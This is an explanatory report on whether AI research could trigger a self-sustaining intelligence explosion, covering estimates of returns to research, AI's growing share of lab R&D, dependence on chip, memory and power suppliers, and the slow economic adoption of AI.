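The tenfold figure is another published estimate and covers every stage of training. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be more than tripling each year, which would lower the return to research and raise the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the loop is getting stronger. The evidence slightly favors their conclusion.

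### Capability and efficiency together

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the range of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does with each chip.

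The slower-improving of the two sets the long-run pace, so an explosion requires both to have returns above 1. Tadepalli calculates each return by comparing progress with the growth in research staff at leading laboratories, where staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI efficiency is improving. In the main one, the inference compute needed for a given score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen 3.2-fold a year. The weighted average of all four is 2.5-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At that return, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to sustain the next doubling. One of the four, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 9% a year, gets a weight of one sixth. On its own, it would imply a return of only about 0.1.

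Tadepalli measures capability by "time horizon", a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. With σ between tasks at 0.61, the return to capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

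The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli included tasks longer than one hour, the figure would fall to about 30% and the return to capability would be about 1.4, which is still above 1 but gives much weaker support for expecting an explosion.

To see how these uncertainties combine, he runs 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

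| Which returns are above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published estimates, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing that uncertainty about efficiency matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Efficiency also has the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations.

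The model's biggest omission is compute for experiments and training runs. It includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so if experiments or training runs are bottlenecks, an explosion is harder than the simulations suggest. The model also leaves out full automation of research, since some tasks always remain for people, and it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient. Both omissions could make an explosion easier than the simulations suggest. The growth rates also come from different years, so it is uncertain whether the figure of 1.07 is really above 1.

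Tadepalli's result is more favourable to an explosion than Cunningham and colleagues', but the two are compatible. His condition describes where research is heading as AI takes over more of it, while their 9% is how much AI has added so far, with people still doing most of the work.

### Researchers working in parallel

Even 20 million AI researchers might not speed up research much if, as Trammell warns, only a limited number could do useful work in parallel. An early experiment suggests that this limit could matter. METR researchers measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars. One explanation is that the agents quickly find the easy improvements and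 can't find the harder ones. If so, a laboratory would gain more from a more capable AI than from another million copies of the one it has. However, the result comes from a single agent run on one narrow problem, and a newer model might get further.

Training time is another limit. A frontier training run can take three months or more, but the finite-date explosion that Ord describes requires ever shorter cycles of AI improvement. Laboratories can save some time by improving an existing model after its main training instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress that allows.

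Copies of today's AI models tend to think alike, but this may be easier to overcome. Trammell expects laboratories to eventually train AI teams that are more varied than human teams.

### How much research AI now does

AI already does a large and fast-growing part of AI research, according to the laboratories' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. People supervised the work Claude led only at a high level.

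Anthropic got these figures by dividing its research into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it took, and having its own models help rate how far AI had automated it. The company published overall shares but not the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the figures. Other evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

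None of these shares measures acceleration. Suppose AI takes over 26% of a laboratory's work without using staff time or other resources, and the staff spend the time they save on the other 74%. If the AI can keep up, the laboratory gets at most 1.35 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.74). This 35% gain happens only once. For progress to keep speeding up, the improved research has to produce a better AI, which has to improve research again by enough to continue the process. By Cunningham and colleagues' condition, a 35% gain would be enough if it came from a model improvement of less than two ECI points. If it took ten points, the gain would be far too small.

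The shares also count all staff time, or all code, as equally useful. Choosing which large experiment to run may take little time and matter more than thousands of lines of routine code. AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but the company's engineers reported only a fourfold gain in productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so AI could do a rising share of the work without progress speeding up.

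### Whether progress is already speeding up

A better test is whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the rate is 1.9 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

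Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates of the current rate of progress range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate under different analyses, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

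The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If Cunningham and colleagues' other figures are right, his estimate implies that AI raised research effort by only about 30% to 60% over their 16 ECI points. That is far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported, but it overlaps with the lower end of METR's survey.

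Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He published in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and this last point is now his weakest. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support him only in part. They find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last.

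The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel responds to doubts about automating AI research by comparing it with mathematics. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will follow because a computer can check many of its results, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A critic replied that most of the work is choosing good measures and collecting the data to improve on them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that better data contributed more than better architectures to progress in models' initial training between 2019 and 2026. But he found that the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI could learn to do.

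This answer is reasonable for the parts of research that produce quick, clear results. It is less convincing for experiments that are informative only at frontier size, because they can take months and many chips to run even when their results are easy to check. AI can practise on thousands of mathematical problems with the compute that one such experiment uses.

METR's and Naam's findings conflict less than they appear to, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed research up a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop has about 0.56 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. By the same calculation as for Engelbart's tools, AI would eventually multiply the growth rate from new staff and chips by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Progress could therefore more than double in speed while a laboratory kept hiring people and buying chips, then slow down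 when it stopped. METR's data come from a company whose computing capacity was still growing, so they can't show what would happen on a fixed stock.

Smith doubts that an explosion is the right thing to argue about, since AI is improving very rapidly anyway. The dispute matters more for where a takeoff happens, because a laboratory with a self-sustaining loop could keep accelerating through a cut in its supplies, while one with a loop half as strong would need new chips to keep up its pace.

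## How far a leading lab depends on its suppliers

Leading AI laboratories write their own software but buy nearly everything that runs it. A designer such as Nvidia plans the circuits for their chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which can print features smaller than a virus. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the processor to the memory, a step known as advanced packaging. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips but also rely on TSMC to make them.

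Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that production grows only as fast as the slowest link. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, puts the time to build a chip factory at two to four years, and sometimes longer. The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* gives the waits for memory and power equipment. Most links have few suppliers and take years to expand:

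| Link | Main suppliers | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with about two thirds of AI computing capacity, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Weeks to start making a new design, about a year to match the existing stock |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML alone | Three to four years in the expansion it announced in 2022 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced chips | Two to four years |
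| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | One to two years' wait, longer for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Two to three years to ease the shortage of 2023 |
| Transformers | Several large manufacturers | Two to three years' wait |
| Large gas turbines | Mainly GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi | About five years' wait |
| Grid connection | The local grid operator | Often years, and four to eight if it needs a new transmission line |
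| Land | Many owners, but usually one local authority to grant permission | Months to years |
| Capital | A few technology companies and their investors | Quick while investors stay confident |

Money is not the main shortage at present. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. Some laboratories don't own the chips they use. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to its rival SpaceXAI.

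### The shortage of chips and memory

In November 2025 the head of TSMC said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. By May 2026, TSMC had sold its newest type of capacity through 2028, along with the whole output of an Arizona factory it had not started to build. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough packaging.

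Today's limits come largely from decisions that suppliers made several years ago. CNAS reports that TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. They had reason to be careful, since chipmakers had lost money after the pandemic by expanding to meet orders that turned out to be partly duplicates. Repeated slumps have also reduced the memory business from more than twenty significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. TSMC keeps some capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at a lower price, so a lab can't always get chips sooner by offering to pay more.

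The memory shortage has spread well beyond AI. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for an AI chip displaces several that could have gone into phones and computers. The market researcher IDC forecasts that smartphone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, which would leave them a quarter below their 2025 level (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC also expects PC shipments to fall 11.2% in 2027 and no relief from the memory shortage until late 2028 (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

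The large cloud companies are also paying heavily for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that their capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory making up 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If they spent $100 in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $93 on memory, and $297 in 2027, including $202 on memory. Spending on everything else would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027. Part of the increase in total spending goes to higher prices rather than more equipment. This is Baumol's cost disease within the AI industry, and memory makers collect much of the gain.

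A chip shortage can hold back economic output, AI capability or both, depending on how the lab responds. The lab can ration customers, raise prices, run fewer experiments or train smaller models. Anthropic, for instance, tightened usage limits at busy hours in 2026. If labs ration customers to protect research, a shortage may reduce economic output well before it slows capability.

### Limits on power and land

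Electricity was the tightest constraint in 2024 and 2025, and for some companies it still is. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, roughly double their use in 2025. It warned that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that not all will be built.

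Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If both trends continued, AI's electricity use would rise by nearly 80% a year, or about eighteenfold by 2030. So either the growth in AI computing power slows well before then, or the agency's projection is much too low.

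Some developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, but they also have to wait for gas turbines. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6.

Part of the delay is procedural, and better procedures could shorten it. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting in grid connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms as well as data centres. It estimates that grid upgrades and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect fairly soon.

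Local residents can also stop a project. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of tens of gigawatts, so the loss is noticeable, but a developer who loses one site can often look for another. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes growing opposition from communities worried about energy bills and the environment.

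### Why shortages and fast growth coexist

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing quickly despite the many shortages. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that the total was doubling every seven months. A newer estimate, dated 29 October in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is of the capacity added each quarter. These additions have doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of chips.

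A chip shortage means only that buyers want more chips than suppliers can deliver at current prices. A lab that wants to triple its capacity but can only double it is short of chips, even though it is growing very fast. Supply has been able to grow this quickly for two reasons.

The performance of leading AI chips has risen about 1.6-fold a year, so increasing computing power 2.5-fold in a year takes only about 56% more chips. AI companies have also taken over production lines that used to serve other industries. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. If AI's use of advanced processor production grew 56% a year and total capacity stayed the same, AI would use all of it in a little under five years. The actual limit is closer, because newer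 AI chips use more silicon each and TSMC's most suitable lines are already full. Once AI uses all of a production line's capacity, further growth depends on new factories.

A single laboratory can keep outbidding other buyers for longer than the AI industry as a whole can. In 2025 the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold. At those rates, a lab's share of the world total grows by about a third each year. Shortages that slow AI as a whole may therefore help the richest laboratories pull ahead of poorer ones.

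### Dependence on government

A government can cut a lab off from its customers much faster than a chip shortage can. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" for early government access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, an October analysis in *Lawfare* describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

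Withdrawing a model from sale cuts the revenue that pays for chips, but doesn't necessarily stop the laboratory from using the model for research. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $30 billion a year in April, or about $1.6 billion every 19 days, though it could still sell its other models. The interruption was too short to show how long a laboratory could keep growing without its best products, but it showed that a government can make a leading laboratory comply almost at once, at least while the laboratory has offices, staff and customers within its jurisdiction.

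Governments also affect who gets chips. In March 2026, uncertainty over American rules held up Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China. Nvidia switched the TSMC capacity it had reserved for those chips to making newer ones for OpenAI, Google and other American buyers.

### Three loops

AI could make a leading lab less dependent on its suppliers by taking over their work. Davidson and colleagues, at the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops by how much of that work AI does. In the software loop, AI improves AI software. In the chip technology loop, it also does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

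| Loop | Time for one round | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, less for changes made after a model's main training | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Years | 80% |

The loop most likely to sustain acceleration is also the slowest. Most of the delay in the chip technology loop comes from producing the chips. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but at the recent growth rate of Nvidia's sales, making as many chips as already exist takes about a year.

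In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say that progress accelerates only if the return to research, r, is above 1. For software they use an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they put the chance of acceleration at only about half.

For chip technology they start from an r of about 5, the same strong historical return to hardware research that dominated the explosion condition. They cut it to 3 because thinking is only about 60% of what goes into hardware research, then double it because better chips also allow more capable models. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and lower it again because engineers may be approaching physical limits. The step from 5 to 3 assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and equipment is 1. If σ is lower and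 researchers have to wait for test wafers from factories, extra thinking adds less and r could fall much further.

The case for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is at least 1 if they need nothing else, and any improvement in their design raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it. The 80% is high largely because this loop, by definition, includes all its inputs.

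Davidson and colleagues put the chance at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. If the first two loops succeeded or failed independently and one success was enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or 82.5%. Their 75% is lower, which fits their view that the same problem could weaken several loops, for example if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research. All these odds are rough judgements about whether the technology could accelerate. They assume that AI has already automated the work in question and leave out regulation and conflict, so they are not forecasts that it will accelerate.

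### Making do with existing chips

A lab with enough chips might stop needing new ones. Davidson and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reached physical limits. They estimate that this would be enough for four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with no new hardware.

The lab may have plenty of room to improve its software, but it also has to improve it fast enough. If it gets no more chips while its rivals' computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will have 40% of the capacity it needs to match them after one year and 16% after two. If its rivals' software also triples in efficiency each year, the lab's has to improve 7.5-fold a year to keep up. A software intelligence explosion could easily make up the difference, but Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a feedback loop with about half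 the strength it needs to sustain itself, which probably couldn't.

Existing chips would last long enough for the attempt. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. Even if each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 8% of its chips a year. Electricity is a more immediate weakness, since a utility, landlord or government can cut off a data centre's power in an afternoon.

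### Directing other people's factories

AI could also help existing suppliers produce more. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a first stage of rapid industrial growth in which AI directs human workers. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells each one what to do next and coordinates whole factories. They estimate that this could double each worker's output and triple each organisation's, while displaced office workers double the number of people in manual jobs. Altogether, they expect about ten times as much physical output.

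The estimate seems much too high for the suppliers that matter most here. Davidson and Hadshar get the threefold gain by comparing the best firms with average ones, but TSMC and ASML are already the best in their fields. More manual workers also wouldn't help much in a chip factory that is short of clean rooms and lithography machines. AI direction would probably help more with building factories, laying cables and making electrical transformers, where ordinary management and labour account for more of the delay.

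This would speed up the suppliers, but the laboratory would still depend on them. Their workers could still strike, their owners could still sell to someone else, and the government could still intervene. The laboratory would gain influence over suppliers that relied on its advice, but a rival with a similar model could gain influence in the same way.

### A closed set of factories

A laboratory with no suppliers would need a set of factories that could together make every machine and material they use, including more factories. Hanson doubted that futurists had understood how much this involves. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, a machine that made 99% of its own parts still needed one expensive chip from outside.

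Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast such a set could grow. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If manufacturers put all that value into new capital, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

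The $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers rely on, which a closed set would also have to double. The calculation treats a dollar of food processing as if it could become a dollar of lithography machines.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. This requires a customer who pays $30 an hour and a factory that can already make the robot. The short payback time is good evidence that companies would want to build robots, but much weaker evidence about how fast robots could build everything they need.

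Nobody seems to have counted how many kinds of input the smallest closed set that makes AI chips would need. The most detailed official tables of the American economy distinguish about 400 industries, and customs officials worldwide use a list of more than 5,000 kinds of goods. A closed set could leave out many of these, such as clothing and wine, but a single customs category can cover hundreds of parts. ASML's most advanced machines contain more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. The smallest set probably needs thousands of distinct inputs, though nobody can be confident of that.

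A designer who cared more about independence than cost could shorten the list of suppliers. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 without ASML's most advanced type of lithography machine, the hardest machine in the chain to make. A closed set of suppliers could do without that machine by accepting chips like the A100, but these would use roughly three times as much electricity as Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, for the same work. The set would still need older lithography machines, which are also very hard to make.

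The set of factories might not have to make everything it needs, either. A 1980 NASA study proposed a self-copying factory on the Moon that would make at least 90% of what it needed. Rockets would bring the rest from Earth, including its electronics. A growing set of factories could stockpile the parts it couldn't make. If it doubled in size every year, a stock a thousand times its first year's needs would last almost ten years. This works for parts that are small and needed in small numbers. It is less useful to an AI laboratory, because chips are what it wants the factories to produce in bulk.

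Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that people have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard particular technologies are to build. They know of only one public attempt to work out a technology's design under explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and finds that it could double in weeks. A lab may therefore find it easier to do without outside suppliers for electricity than for chips.

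### Delay and prevention

Most of the limits described here delay a lab but don't stop it. It takes two to four years to get a new chip factory and about five to get a turbine. Very high profits would encourage suppliers to expand. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or more, and predicts that trillions of dollars of investment would follow.

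Even the slowest loop might speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three would take eighteen months in total, and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. More than half of that time would go on the first eightfold increase, so outsiders would have most of their influence early on.

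To prevent a takeoff, or keep it from being local, suppliers or governments would have to withhold what the laboratory needs until doing so no longer mattered. China provides the best evidence of what withholding supplies can do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines. Huawei now makes its own AI chips through a separate supply chain, and accounted for about 6% of the chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of that year. Yet it finds that only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

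The controls have clearly held China back but haven't stopped it. A laboratory cut off in the same way would have far fewer factories, engineers and smugglers than China. It might have much better AI, which would help most with design and least with making up for a lack of experience in running a chip factory. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian countries could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to build human-level AI.

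A general memory shortage slows AI progress for everyone, but the richest laboratory can outbid the rest and may end up with a larger share of the memory. If ASML, TSMC or a government refuses just one laboratory, the others carry on, so the refusal limits concentration even if total progress hardly slows. Suppliers with few or no competitors could therefore do a lot to prevent a local takeoff, provided they noticed in time and were willing to lose their best customer.

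## What workers and adopters still contribute

A laboratory with all the chips it wanted would still rely on people outside it in three ways. Workers do the tasks AI can't yet do, from wiring buildings to examining patients. Customers pay for AI, and laboratories spend the money on more compute. People who use AI in real settings give it problems to practise on and find out whether its answers work.

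These three channels affect a takeoff differently. If AI can't do some essential tasks, output grows more slowly, but AI research slows only if those tasks are part of research or of supplying the laboratory. If customers buy less AI, the laboratory has less to spend on chips. If AI can learn some skills only through use, slow adoption directly limits what it can do.

### How much firms use AI

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% said their firms used AI, but the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. Around nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The average productivity gain over those three years was 0.29%.

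The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of about 2.3%, which would add roughly 0.75 percentage points a year to growth. That is well below what is needed to reach even the 4–5% growth that Moll and Imas use as a baseline. American employees, however, expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

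The survey would miss very large gains at a few firms. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that expected to double its productivity counted the same as one that expected an 8% gain. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet. The executives have predicted their own sales and employment well a year ahead, but that record doesn't cover a technology that improves as fast as AI.

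Adoption has grown since then. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. These figures are lower than the survey's 69% partly because most American businesses are very small. Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives the most recent averages as 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

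The overall share of businesses that tell the Census Bureau they use AI is rising by about eight percentage points a year, compared with a little over two for electric motors in American factories between 1899 and about 1920. But a business can answer yes after one employee has used a chatbot. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption at most firms was widespread but shallow and consisted mainly of subscriptions.

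Few firms have changed their staffing because of AI. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. 2.3% said it had increased employment, and 2.0% said it had reduced it.

### What the productivity figures show

American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is respectable growth, but far slower than a takeoff would produce.

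The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, shows the clearest sign of an effect. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Its productivity has grown by about 7.7% a year since 2010. Growth in the latest year was six points above that rate, which added around 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth in the whole economy.

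That would be a large contribution from one small sector, but AI may not have caused all of it. Data centres employ few people, so building more of them also raises the sector's output per worker. Part of the gain may therefore come from selling AI services rather than from using AI to do other work.

Economists disagree about whether AI has affected national productivity figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on total productivity is still small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national improvement. Imas is more optimistic, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward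 revision to the official data shows signs of gains from AI.

Building AI has a more obvious effect on output than using it. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. Some of this growth came at the expense of home building, which shrank as data centres crowded it out. This kind of growth would stop if companies stopped expanding their data centres, even if everyone kept using AI.

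### When physical work stays scarce

Adoption will probably deepen, so the small effects so far don't tell us much about the long run. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu ask what would happen if AI took over all the work that people can do remotely. Their model divides the economy into an "intelligence" sector, which covers that work, and a physical sector, where someone or something has to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical even though they take a lot of thought. About 30% of workers start in the physical sector.

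The two sectors' outputs, P for physical and I for intelligence, combine through the CES formula:

output = (0.2 × P^ρ + 0.8 × I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the sectors at 0.6, so that they are complements. They borrow this value from studies of labour and capital in American manufacturing, because nobody has measured it for these two sectors. They also try a value of 1.33. If both sectors start at 1 and only the intelligence sector grows, total output is:

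| Output of the intelligence sector | σ = 0.6 | σ = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.6, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, but raising intelligence from 100 to 1,000 adds only about a fifth. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. The ceiling depends heavily on the weight of the physical sector, which they set at 0.2 for illustration. The ceiling would be about 32 with a weight of 0.1 and under 5 with a weight of 0.35.

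Workers who lose intelligence jobs can move to physical ones, but they have to share the existing machines and buildings. With the paper's starting values, moving everyone into the physical sector more than triples its workforce but raises its output by only about 70%.

AI's takeover of intelligence tasks has two opposite effects on wages. Abundant AI makes physical workers more valuable, for example by helping a restaurant plan its purchases, but displaced workers compete for physical jobs and push down pay there. In the main simulation, the amount of AI stays fixed as it takes over more tasks, and wages rise and then fall. If AI instead doubles every six months and takes over all intelligence tasks within five years, wages rise quickly and then level off. With σ at 1.33 and AI doubling every two years, wages fall before automation is complete, then grow without limit.

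The main simulation shows that wages could rise and then fall, but it doesn't forecast that they will. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the weights to illustrate this possibility, and wages rise throughout if the physical sector's weight is 0.35. In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs is falling, so that share is worth watching.

Kording and Marinescu also count the small productivity gains from chatbots as evidence of saturation. One study they cite found that Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. But light use would also produce small gains. If executives use AI for an hour and a half a week, we can't tell from its small effect on their firms whether more intelligence would be of little value.

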